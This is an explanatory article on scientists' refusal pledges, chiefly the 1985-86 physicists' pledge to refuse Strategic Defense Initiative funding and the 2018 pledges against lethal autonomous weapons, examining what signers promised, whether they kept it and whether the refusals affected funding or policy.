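# Scientists' collective pledges to refuse work on weapons and dangerous AI

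## What is a refusal pledge, and how could it stop a project?

A refusal pledge is a joint public promise by many people not to do a named kind of work or take money for it. Physicists organised a large one in 1985 against an American missile defence programme, and AI researchers organised another in 2018 against weapons that choose their own targets. Advanced weapons need experts, so a pledge could stop a project if enough experts refused to work on it, but there are usually others who can replace them.

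The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars", was a research programme that followed a speech by President Reagan in March 1983. By May 1986, some 6,500 university scientists had pledged to refuse its money, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. But an SDI spokesman told the newspaper that his office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of that year and could fund only a tenth of them. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who gave the newspaper some of the signature figures, expected the pledge to have an effect but conceded that plenty of people would still do the work.

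On those numbers, even if nine in ten applicants had joined the refusers, the office would still have had enough proposals to spend its money on, though they might have been worse. The organisers hoped to make Congress reconsider funding SDI rather than to create a labour shortage.

### What a signer owes

The easiest way to distinguish between kinds of lists of scientists' names is by what they commit the people on them to afterwards. SDI signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", in the wording that the American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional body, reproduces, so anyone who signed and later took an SDI grant broke that promise.

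People who sign a petition ask somebody else to act and promise nothing themselves. In June 1986, scientists from government and industrial laboratories used *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* to urge lawmakers to limit SDI to the scale of exploratory research. The letter contained no promise to refuse funding because, according to *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* in Physics Today, laboratory staff had little say over where their funding came from, and for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. Journalists often don't distinguish pledges from petitions. When more than 500 British scientists promised to refuse SDI funding, The Scientist's headline was *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

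In a boycott of an institution, people cut off all dealings with it, harmless ones included, until it changes its behaviour. In April 2018, fifty researchers refused to collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean university, because of one centre's links with the arms company Hanwha Systems, as the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield recounts in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The Illinois physicist John Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, also called the SDI pledge a boycott, and so does *Discursive Choices*, a scholarly study of the campaign as a social movement. The word is fair, but the pledge was narrower than the KAIST boycott, because signers refused only SDI money and could still take other Pentagon grants.

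It also matters whether a person or an employer refuses the work. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina shared the worry about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research. He distinguished a university's decision to turn down SDI funding from a professor's. A university's refusal binds even the professors who disagree with it, whereas a pledge binds only the people who sign it, though colleagues can pressure each other.

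A person can resign without going public or coordinating with anyone, but resigning usually takes a greater personal sacrifice than signing a pledge. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall.

Finally, signers of a call for a ban want governments to forbid the work for everyone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs open letters on AI, combined such a call with a promise in its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Signers called for laws against these weapons and, since there weren't any, promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. The institute also hosts the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition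 on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This statement contains no promise, so an engineer could sign it and still train a frontier model without breaking her word.

### How refusing might work

A refusal pledge works most directly by withholding labour. If people with a rare skill refuse to work on a project that needs them, the project slows down, pays more or makes do with worse staff. In 2020, Belfield thought AI researchers were well placed to do this because their employers depended on highly skilled workers and could not easily replace them, which made disputes with staff expensive. But he also reported estimates of the world's AI talent that ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and he expected the supply to grow. Conn (2018) reports in *AI Companies, Researchers,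 Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that the 2018 weapons pledge launched with 2,400 individual signers. If all of them were AI specialists, they made up about a tenth of the field on the low estimate and under 1% on the high one.

If a refusal pledge works by withholding labour, there should be signs of a shortage, such as posts that stay open, grants that nobody claims, deadlines missed for lack of staff, or managers hiring people they had previously turned away. The queue of SDI proposals is evidence against such a shortage, at least in basic research. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the programme. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic research, so most of the work was of a kind that university scientists were not being asked to do.

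A refusal can also have a legitimacy effect, damaging a project's standing with the people who fund or approve it. In the APS version of their pledge, the organisers of the SDI boycott wrote that researchers who took part in the programme would lend their institution's name to a dubious effort when its backers wanted prestigious names to win over Congress. Signers at Princeton hoped in October 1985 to create the impression that the scientific community did not support SDI, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. When replacements are plentiful, this effect holds up better than the loss of labour, because a less famous laboratory can run the experiment but can't supply Princeton's name.

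Evidence for a legitimacy effect would be lawmakers or funders who cited the refusal when they cut a budget, or managers who changed their plans to avoid embarrassment. A budget cut alone wouldn't be enough, because the same scientists were usually doing other things that could have caused it. Kogut wrote that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members of Congress, but he was arguing for the boycott at the time. The laboratory scientists' letter came out in the same period, as did a poll in which physicists opposed SDI by nearly two to one. Congress could have learned that physicists disliked the programme even if none had refused funding. The best reply is that scientists who sign a pledge give up money, unlike those who answer a poll, so a pledge is a more convincing sign of how strongly they feel. That's plausible, but it needs evidence that lawmakers saw it that way.

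The third and slowest route is for signers to help establish a norm or law that also binds people who never signed. Belfield analyses this using the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how something works, principles about what is right, and a policy goal. His precedent is the role of nuclear scientists and strategists in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He judged that by 2020 AI researchers had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda but had not won a ban or blocked military research.

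Evidence that a pledge had changed the rules would be a treaty, national law or employer's rule, together with some sign that the pledge influenced the people who wrote it. There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have been discussing the matter, gave experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding. Even if this leads to a binding treaty, it will be hard to tell how much the pledge contributed, because the convention's members agreed to take up the subject in 2013, five years before anyone signed the pledge.

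### Keeping the promise and stopping the project

People tend to confuse two questions when they ask whether a pledge "worked". The first is adherence, or whether the signers did what they promised. The second is deterrence, or whether their refusal stopped the project, slowed it, shrank it or made it worse.

Judging whether signers kept a pledge requires a clear promise, a known list of signers and a record of what they did later. The SDI promise is fairly clear, since accountants can usually tell where a grant came from. The 2018 promise not to "support" autonomous weapons is much vaguer. It is unclear whether a researcher supports them by publishing a better method for recognising people in video, or whether a company does by selling the same chips to everyone. The record of what signers did is often an even bigger problem, because much military work is secret, so finding no violations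 in public documents is weak evidence that there were none.

Some promises are also very easy to keep. James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that the vast majority of signers worked in fields "not germane" to the programme. He had every reason to say so, but the logic holds. A cosmologist whom nobody would have asked to work on missile defence can keep the pledge by carrying on as before. The laboratory staff were closest to the work and would have given up the most by making such a promise, but the letter that circulated among them promised nothing. A very high adherence rate across all signers may therefore mean very little. The rate among signers who had a real offer and a reason to take it would be more useful.

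Showing that a pledge deterred a project requires a comparison with what would have happened without the pledge. Nobody can observe that, so investigators look instead at a similar programme that nobody refused to join, the timing of cuts and delays, or the testimony of the officials who made the decisions. A project that shrinks after a pledge may have shrunk because it cost too much or the technology failed, and a project that grows might have grown faster without the pledge.

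Adherence and deterrence are separate tests, and a pledge can pass either one and fail the other. If every SDI signer kept the promise for life but the office gave its grants to other applicants, adherence would be perfect, yet the pledge would not deter the project by withholding labour. A pledge may also affect a project's legitimacy in the week the names are published, before any signer has had a chance to break it. KAIST soon declared that it would not work on autonomous weapons, as Belfield notes, so the boycott against it hardly had to be carried out.

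### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Both promises of 2018 concern autonomous weapons, and whether people kept them depends on what the term covers. Most campaigners use "lethal autonomous weapon" to mean one that selects and attacks human targets without a person making the decision. The Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) uses a broader definition, which covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then trigger the attack when something fits a stored "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon may use AI, but it doesn't have to.

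Governments have moved towards something similar. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts who discuss these weapons at the UN, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a similar definition, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The word "identify" had been one of the most contested points a year earlier, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. The word matters because, if a weapon has to perform all three functions to qualify, one whose operator identifies the target may fall outside the definition.

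A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definitions above. It may fly on autopilot, but people select its targets and fire its weapons, as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A* explains. An armed drone that circles over an area, picks out a person who fits a target profile and strikes without anyone's approval meets all of them. According to the ICRC, some of these "loitering munitions" already choose their own targets, although armies have generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships.

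The disputed example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a human supervisor stands ready to cancel. The ICRC counts it as autonomous. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, a weapon isn't excluded from the definition just because it can be used to destroy objects without killing anyone. But the principle behind the 2018 pledge was that no machine should decide to take a human life, and a gun aimed at missiles hardly violates that. A signer who helped build one could defend the work on that principle, though a critic could reply that the pledge describes the weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". The signer's argument seems slightly stronger.

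A second borderline case depends on who picks the target. In a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 talks, the chair distinguished between attacking a particular formation chosen by military personnel and attacking a whole class of targets from which the weapon selects. A weapon used in the second way remains within the definition. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart because, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

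Campaigners respond to such cases by calling for meaningful human control, the standard that a person must have real authority over a weapon's use of force. How much authority is enough remains in dispute. The *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the coalition Stop Killer Robots, argued that nobody can meaningfully answer for a weapon without such control. Another campaign group, Article 36, proposed in *Target profiles* (2020) to secure it through rules on the profiles themselves. Governments have preferred a softer phrase. The GGE on LAWS draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", through measures such as limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Turkey then said, according to the United Nations transcript, that this should not be read as constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Russia and the United States had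 references to predictability and explainability removed from the final report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A company that signed in 2018 and its critics can therefore sincerely disagree about whether its weapon keeps a human in control.

### The three cases by date

| Date | Who promised | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
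| 1985–86 | About 6,500 US university scientists by May 1986 | Neither to seek nor to accept SDI money |
| April 2018 | 50 researchers | Not to collaborate with any part of KAIST |
| June–July 2018 | Over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals at launch; the online list now shows 5,218 signatures | Neither to take part in nor to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons |

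## What did the physicists who refused "Star Wars" money promise, and did they keep it?

When President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, he asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The system would need sensors to spot Soviet missiles in flight, lasers or interceptors to destroy them, and computers to run the defence. Thomsen (2018) points out in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* that even one warhead reaching its target would be devastating. If the Soviet Union fired 5,000 warheads, a shield that stopped 99% of them would still let 50 through.

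In autumn 1984 the SDI office set up its Innovative Science and Technology branch, led by James Ionson, to fund research at universities and small businesses. The branch began recruiting academics in earnest the following spring. At a March 1985 meeting, Ionson told university researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and make Congress more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. His branch handed out a briefing document that described the response from universities, businesses and government laboratories as "immediate and overwhelming", according to the journalist Steve Nadis in Science for the People's *Science and the Military*.

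That boast provoked the pledge, and the talk of influencing Congress made physicists even angrier. MIT's president, Paul Gray, protested that SDI officials were trying to use universities as "political instruments". Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, recalls the SDI office saying that it was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that a grant to somebody at MIT would give it something real to sell.

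Gronlund, then a student, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, began campaigning against SDI grants at Cornell in May 1985 and took a petition round the faculty in mid-June, Physics Today reported. At the University of Illinois, the physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman wrote another. No arms control group had asked them to. The two pairs later merged their texts into one national pledge.

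### What the signers promised

The Illinois signers said they would "not apply for or accept support" from the SDI organisation. The national pledge kept Cornell's wording, "neither to solicit nor accept". *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* records that eight people in Berkeley's computer science division, among them Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, signed the Illinois text in late 1985. The wording of the two pledges differed, but accepting almost any SDI grant would have broken either one.

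The national text, which Thomsen reproduces in full, opens by objecting that a defence reliable enough to protect the American population "is not technically feasible". Kogut and Weissman's earlier version in Illinois had included the words "in the foreseeable future". Dropping them made the claim stronger and harder to defend, since few physicists could know what engineers would manage in fifty years.

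The signers also argued that a partial defence would be worse than none, because the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overwhelm it and more defences to match it, and arms control agreements would suffer. They called SDI a step towards weapons and a strategy "likely to trigger a nuclear holocaust". The pledge does not explain why, but the usual reasoning was that a partial defence couldn't stop a full attack but might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit first. Each side could then fear that the other was preparing to strike. Kogut wrote that space weapons "would both threaten and invite a first strike".

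The third reason for refusing was academic freedom. SDI grouped researchers into consortia, so a university team doing open work would probably have to collaborate closely with teams doing secret work. SDI officials conceded that they might classify any unclassified project that succeeded, and export law could also restrict publication.

The organisers then addressed colleagues who opposed SDI but meant to take its money anyway. There were probably many of them. Physics Today reported on a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, conducted for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. It found that 62% opposed deploying SDI systems and 23% were in favour, but 77% supported basic laboratory research on SDI. A physicist who opposed deployment but supported research might have thought a grant for basic research was harmless. According to the pledge, however, taking part would itself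 "contribute to the political acceptance of SDI". David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, said that every application would convey an endorsement to Congress that no disclaimers could cancel.

Much of the case for refusing the money, rather than just objecting to the program, rests on the claim that taking it would imply endorsement. That claim was fairly convincing here because Ionson had told researchers he wanted to use their names that way. It would ordinarily be weak, since nobody assumes that a chemist with a Navy grant endorses naval strategy.

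The promise did not cover other Pentagon money, even for related research, and it set no end date, penalty or procedure for checking compliance. It also did not address existing grants that were transferred to the SDI office. In early 1986 Seth Shulman reported in *Science for the People* that the office had taken over some researchers' funding, in several cases without telling them beforehand. One such case, at Boston College, became known only when the *Chronicle of Higher Education* printed a list of academics with SDI money. A signer could have broken the promise this way without applying for SDI money.

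### Who signed

The pledge spread quickly, reaching more than 40 campuses by October 1985, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). NZPA-Reuter reported that 42 of 56 physicists signed at Princeton and 53 of 73 at Illinois. The national totals grew as follows.

| Date | Signers in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
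| Late 1985 | Over 2,400 professors and 1,700 graduate students | Science for the People |
| 13 May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students | Physics Today |
| January 1988 | More than 7,000 in all | Science for the People |

In May 1986, Kogut told the Los Angeles Times that 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed the pledge. By 1988, the American signers included 19 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry. The Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, a rival group that supported SDI, had about 90 members in mid-1986.

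Engineers were harder to persuade to join the pledge, at least at Illinois. Physics Today reported that the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that 20 to 25 percent of the faculty there had shown some interest in SDI contracts. The most likely applicants worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. The pledge was therefore strongest among physicists, although much of the SDI work was engineering.

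Scientists abroad also signed. Nadis counted over 12,000 signers worldwide by January 1988, including more than 3,000 in Japan, 1,300 in Canada and 750 in England. The British pledge used the Illinois wording. By early November 1986, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in 30 university departments had signed it, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. Britain had nevertheless received £25.7 million in SDI contracts by that autumn, including £8 million for government laboratories, which the university pledge did not cover.

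Nadis's total of 12,000 may include Canadian signatures that were not pledges to refuse SDI money. In November 1985, Physics Today described a national petition in Canada, signed by 750 science and engineering faculty, as asserting that SDI escalated the arms race and violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Signing that statement did not commit anyone to turn down an SDI grant.

### Did they keep it?

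Nobody seems to have published a check of whether the signers kept their pledge. It would have been quite easy to do in 1986 by comparing the organisers' list of signatures with the names of academics with SDI funding, which the *Chronicle* had printed. No case of a signer taking SDI money seems to have come to light, but that is weak evidence if nobody was looking.

Some academics took the money. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes J.R. Shealy, a Cornell electrical engineer who used SDI money to pay for research on growing semiconductor crystals. There is no indication that he had signed the pledge, so his case doesn't show that a signer broke it.

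Ionson's office knew who had applied for its grants and would have gained a lot by showing that prominent signers were among them. But Ionson dismissed most signers as working in irrelevant fields, which would be an odd claim if many of them had applied. He may never have checked, but his dismissal is still the best indirect evidence that few signers openly broke the promise in the first year.

The likelier weakness is that many signers had nothing to refuse. About 43% of those counted in May 1986 were graduate students. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a discussion of research ethics, describes a new student whose supervisor already has a civilian grant, and asks whether it is misleading for her to pledge to refuse SDI money that she never intended to seek. Wright answered such doubts by saying that all the signers were scientists and engineers who could have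 applied. When other academics wanted a general petition against SDI, he worried that it might blur that distinction. He was right to guard it, but a scientist could be eligible for SDI money without wanting it.

Some who refused the money had wanted it. One Berkeley physicist had already sent the SDI office a proposal when he changed his mind and signed the pledge. He told the *San Francisco Examiner* that he would now turn the funds down. Probstein, an MIT mechanical engineer and missile expert, had been offered funding. He thought SDI made no sense, but told Shulman that he "wasn't brave enough to turn the money down immediately" because he feared his other funding would run out. He later turned it down and said he wanted to spend his career on environmental and energy problems instead.

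Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, went further than the pledge required. He had worked on optical computing for 20 years with Air Force money, which the pledge allowed. He told Nadis that he could have made a fine distinction between that money and SDI money but chose not to, because the military had become so interested in the field. He shifted his work to medical imaging.

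These cases show that refusing the money could hurt researchers, but not how often it did. James Melcher, who took the pledge around MIT's engineering departments, said that each signature took at least an hour of discussion. At Princeton, the mathematical physicist Elliott Lieb expected that refusing would probably hurt the individual researchers involved, and a younger colleague, Peter Meyers, said that the military was where the money was.

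The people who gave up most were often acting alone. David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. He had experience with computer-controlled weapons and concluded that nobody could build a shield that people could trust, though he said there was nothing he would rather work on than a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete. He also thought that scientists who worked on SDI let its backers count them as believers.

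Parnas admitted that his own resignation would not stop the programme, but he argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew the shield would be untrustworthy refused to take part. That would work only if enough capable people agreed with him, and those who thought the work feasible had no reason to follow him.

Richard Ruquist resigned from an SDI contractor in February 1987, after about two decades of work on missile defence. He had tolerated the programme while it looked like research that would last decades. He left when the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, spoke of deploying a system within five to ten years, because he thought such a system could only serve a first strike. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (1988), he wrote that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career.

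On this evidence, most signers probably kept the promise in the first few years, and for most of them it took little sacrifice, though a minority of unknown size gave up money they would have liked. There is less evidence about later years. The 2,800 students signed at the start of their careers, and many would have looked for jobs while SDI was still hiring, since President Clinton did not cancel the programme until 1993. Nobody seems to have tracked where they went.

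### Why laboratory staff signed a letter instead

By the end of 1985 the organisers had found people willing to hand out the pledge at Bell Laboratories, IBM and some national laboratories, but had made little progress there. Laboratory staff could lose their jobs if they promised not to do the work. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, told Nadis that a promise not to solicit funds would be meaningless, since most of the staff never had to apply for any.

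Hohenberg and 13 others therefore asked colleagues to sign an open letter to Congress. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) circulated it in March and restricted it to current and former staff of industrial and government laboratories. Their main complaint was that the Reagan administration had given the false impression that scientists were almost unanimously behind SDI. They also asked whether the country could spare the scientists and engineers, and urged Congress to act before the programme's momentum made it irreversible. About 2,100 people from more than 130 laboratories signed, by Nadis's count. One sponsor, J. Carson Mark, had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and been in charge of new weapons design there, which made it hard for SDI officials to dismiss the group as ignorant about weapons.

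Roy Woodruff's experience suggests that laboratory staff had reason to be careful. He managed research on the X-ray laser, one of SDI's most publicised ideas, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. In October 1985 he gave up his post because he thought the physicist Edward Teller had exaggerated the results to senior officials. Woodruff still supported the research and stayed at the laboratory, but he said his managers demoted him to an entry-level analyst's job.

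### Whose academic freedom?

The signers said SDI threatened academic freedom, and some of their critics said the same of the pledge. Ruina thought scientists should judge each other's research on its merits. He argued that when they start to judge which causes are just and press colleagues to refuse a sponsor, the intellectual climate suffers even if nobody imposes a rule. Students made a blunter case in The Harvard Crimson's *A Disquieting Refusal* (1985). They saw SDI as a chance to protect cities in a nuclear attack and urged the physicists to show some professional humility.

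Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that the political pressure had started when Congress and the administration chose to fund SDI over something else, so scientists were free to resist and to tell each other why. Kogut called the risk of nuclear war the overriding reason for the boycott. That doesn't really answer Ruina, since pressure on a junior colleague can be unfair even when the cause is excellent.

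Ruina's objection is strongest in departments where nearly everyone had signed, since an untenured physicist at Princeton would have noticed who hadn't. There is little sign of organised coercion, however. Cornell's vice-president for research, Joseph Ballantyne, saw no real threat to scientists who wanted SDI work. Some campaigners there had wanted to ban it from campus, but he believed they backed off because they saw that a ban would set a dangerous precedent. The Tufts University faculty did vote in October 1985 that the university should refuse SDI proposals. Sheldon Krimsky, who co-sponsored the resolution, argued that SDI had abandoned normal peer review by sending proposals mainly to reviewers inside the Defense Department. The administration declined to enforce the resolution, saying that the university did not prohibit faculty research of any kind.

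The clearest threats came from the military. In 1985 Colonel Paul Theuer, who directed an Army engineering laboratory at the University of Illinois, ordered his staff to end all projects with people who had publicly opposed SDI. He withdrew the order after heavy criticism.

Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, made a more general threat. At his Senate confirmation hearing in July 1985, he said that he was not keen to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, "even for basic research". The following spring, *Science* magazine asked him whether he meant that only people who agreed with Pentagon policy should get its money, and he answered "Absolutely". He added that critics were free to keep their mouths shut and he was free not to give them the money. Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies* reports that Sidney Drell, the president of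 the American Physical Society, found Hicks's suggestion chilling, and that Senator William Proxmire called for Hicks to resign. Hicks then wrote to *Science* that the department applied no political tests, but repeated as a personal view that he did not like subsidising its critics.

If officials had acted on such views, physicists who pledged to give up only SDI money might have lost Air Force grants too. No signer is known to have lost one, but Gary Marchant pointed out in the same issue as Nadis's article that threats that work are the least likely to become public. Hicks also weakened scientists' usual defence of taking SDI money, which was that a grant implied no support. That was harder to say if the Pentagon's research chief wanted to fund only those who shared its aims.

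### How the campaign faded

The campaign collected most of its American signatures in its first year and only about 500 more by January 1988. Wright told Nadis that scientists "tend to fall back into equilibrium" and return to their research once an issue feels less urgent. Weissman said people burned out and were hard to replace, especially after they seemed to have reached their goal. Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge among MIT's physicists, saw little point in continuing because there were few new people to ask and she didn't want to harass those who had already declined.

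Some of the activists went on to oppose military research in general. At Cornell, Chris Moore proposed a broader pledge against all Pentagon funding, arguing that anyone who takes the money endorses the defence budget. In 1987, others used the same method for a pledge against biological weapons research. According to Sojourners' *Defying the Laws of Physics*, Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist who had signed the SDI pledge, thought signing was too easy. He stopped teaching the courses that trained physics students for the profession, to avoid preparing future weapons makers, and called on other physicists to do the same. He said most of his colleagues found this strange or perhaps just uninteresting.

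## Did the physicists' refusal slow the Strategic Defense Initiative?

SDI moved more slowly than its backers intended because it received less money than its managers planned on. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the programme after ten years in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993). It found that Congress appropriated on average 29% less than the administration requested between 1985 and 1993, and that SDI's managers had to cancel contracts and drop alternative technologies. It is harder to tell whether the physicists' refusal contributed, either by leaving SDI short of good scientists or by making Congress less willing to fund it.

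### Did SDI run short of scientists?

The main evidence against a shortage is the 3,000 unsolicited proposals that a spokesman for the SDI office reported in May 1986, when it had money for only a tenth of them. The number is in some doubt because a recruiting drive in spring 1985 had also brought in about 3,000 inquiries, and the spokesman might have been repeating that figure. But he was describing proposals for basic research that had arrived in the first months of 1986, so the two counts were probably separate and similar by coincidence.

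Some of the proposals may have been very short. Vera Kistiakowsky explained in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986) that Ionson's branch asked researchers for "white papers", brief descriptions of what they wanted to do, and then invited some of them to submit formal proposals. A white paper takes much less commitment than a grant application.

The claim about money is easier to check. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986) put the branch's budget for fiscal 1986 at $111 million, of which about $76 million was for its main research programme and the rest for small businesses and medical lasers. By February 1986 the branch had awarded 94 research contracts, worth about $205,000 each on average. At that average, $76 million would pay for about 370 projects, or 12% of the spokesman's 3,000 proposals, and some of the money had to go to existing projects. Even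 if the true number of proposals was a third of that 3,000, the branch had more than twice as many as it could afford. Gronlund's concession that plenty of people would still do the work is consistent with this.

University funding also rose at first. Robert Krinsky, who ran a disarmament group, reported in Science for the People that SDI money for academic institutions grew from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, in constant 1982 dollars. It therefore increased more than fivefold in the year when most of the signers took the pledge. The 1986 figure is larger than the budget of Ionson's branch, so it must include money from other parts of SDI. It may also include money for laboratories that universities ran for the government.

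In 1987 the figure fell by 24%, to $101.3 million, although SDI's total budget grew. If the branch was turning away nine proposals in ten, this drop, the only figure that suggests a labour shortage, more likely reflects a lack of money than a lack of applicants. Congress had just cut SDI's request by a third, and GAO found that such cuts fell disproportionately on advanced technologies, the sort of long-term work that Ionson's branch funded.

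Universities also did very little of SDI's work. The GAO figures for 1985, which are incomplete, break down as follows.

| Who held the contracts | Value in fiscal 1985 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | $719.6 million | 75% |
| Small companies | $80.1 million | 8% |
| Other nonprofit organisations | $78.0 million | 8% |
| Energy Department laboratories | $62.9 million | 7% |
| Educational institutions | $18.6 million | 2% |

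If every university in the country had refused to take part that year, SDI would have had to place about 2% of its contracts elsewhere. By Krinsky's figures, the universities' share was still about 5% in 1986. This fits Worden's remark that very little SDI research was basic research. The people whose refusal could have caused a real shortage worked for companies and weapons laboratories, where the pledge gained little support.

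Meanwhile, the job market for physicists was shifting in SDI's favour. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* noted in June 1986 that the military was paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed petitions. Brookhaven, a national laboratory that did not work on weapons, had started two SDI projects together worth $15.5 million. Susanne Ellis, who ran surveys of physics graduates for the American Institute of Physics, said more and more of them were complaining about their job prospects outside defence. In one typical comment, a graduate reported trouble finding work because they did not want a defence job. Some people in that position will eventually take one.

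### Did it get worse scientists?

The refusal could still have hurt SDI if weaker scientists took the places of the best ones. According to Nadis, Ionson had orders to recruit "the most brilliant minds in our country", and when many of them refused, he reportedly said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one."

Nadis gave no date or occasion for this remark, and he was writing for a magazine that opposed military research. If Ionson said it, he was conceding that some first-rate scientists had turned him down, which fits poorly with his claim that most signers worked in irrelevant fields. The remark still doesn't show that the research suffered. A branch that can pick one proposal in ten may find very good people even if half the top departments won't apply. When Nadis asked an SDI spokesman in October 1987 whether the programme had to rely on less capable researchers,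 the spokesman called the question hypothetical.

SDI's managers showed one sign of worrying about talent. In January 1986 Weinberger, the Defense Secretary, approved a new institute to give SDI technical support, partly because officials thought it would be better at attracting top scientists and engineers, according to GAO. However, they wanted these people to review the programme and oversee how its parts fitted together, which was not the work university physicists were refusing. They also wanted advisers with no commercial interest in the result, and would have needed them even if there had been no boycott.

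SDI had many technical problems, but second-rate staff seem to have caused few of them. Its sensors could not reliably tell warheads from decoys. According to *SDI*, a January 1987 article in Physics Today, the program's officials told senators that putting the system into orbit might take as many as 2,000 space shuttle launches, while NASA hoped to reach 16 a year. At that rate the launches would have taken 125 years. Better physicists might have helped with the decoys, but the launch problem came from the size of the planned system.

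Nobody seems to have compared the quality of SDI's university research with similar work that scientists did not boycott. Any harm might also have taken a long time to appear, because the branch that funded this research was meant to support ideas that might matter in later generations of the system. By the time those ideas were due, the government had changed SDI's mission. The boycott may therefore have lowered the quality of the research, but there is no good evidence that it did, and there is strong evidence that SDI had enough willing people.

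### How much did Congress cut?

If the boycott slowed SDI, it probably did so through the budget. The table shows only Defense Department funding, in billions of dollars. The 1984 figure comes from Hale (1987), testimony by a Congressional Budget Office official, and the rest come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. The US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so Congress settled most of the 1987 budget during 1986.

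| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | – | 1.0 | – |
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 21% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 26% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |

The 1984 money went to missile defence projects that later became part of SDI. For 1990, Congress appropriated $4.0 billion but authorised only $3.6 billion. The cut was 22% measured by the authorised amount.

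Published figures for the 1988 SDI request range from $5.2 billion to $5.8 billion because people counted different things. The administration asked for $5.2 billion for the Defense Department and nearly $0.6 billion for the Energy Department, which worked on ideas such as the X-ray laser. Nadis's figure of $5.7 billion is close to the combined total of nearly $5.8 billion. Scribner, in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, put the request at $5.4 billion, which matches the administration's plan for 1988 from a year earlier. For 1987, he compared a request that left out the Energy Department with an appropriation that included it, which makes the cut look smaller than it was.

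Congress began cutting SDI's budget requests before the pledge existed. In 1984 it cut the 1985 request by 21%. In May 1985, when Gronlund and Wright were only beginning to campaign at Cornell, a House subcommittee agreed to cut the 1986 request by $1.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in ‘Star War’ Funds Request*. That would have left $2.5 billion. Congress eventually approved $2.8 billion, more than the subcommittee had proposed, after the pledge had begun to spread.

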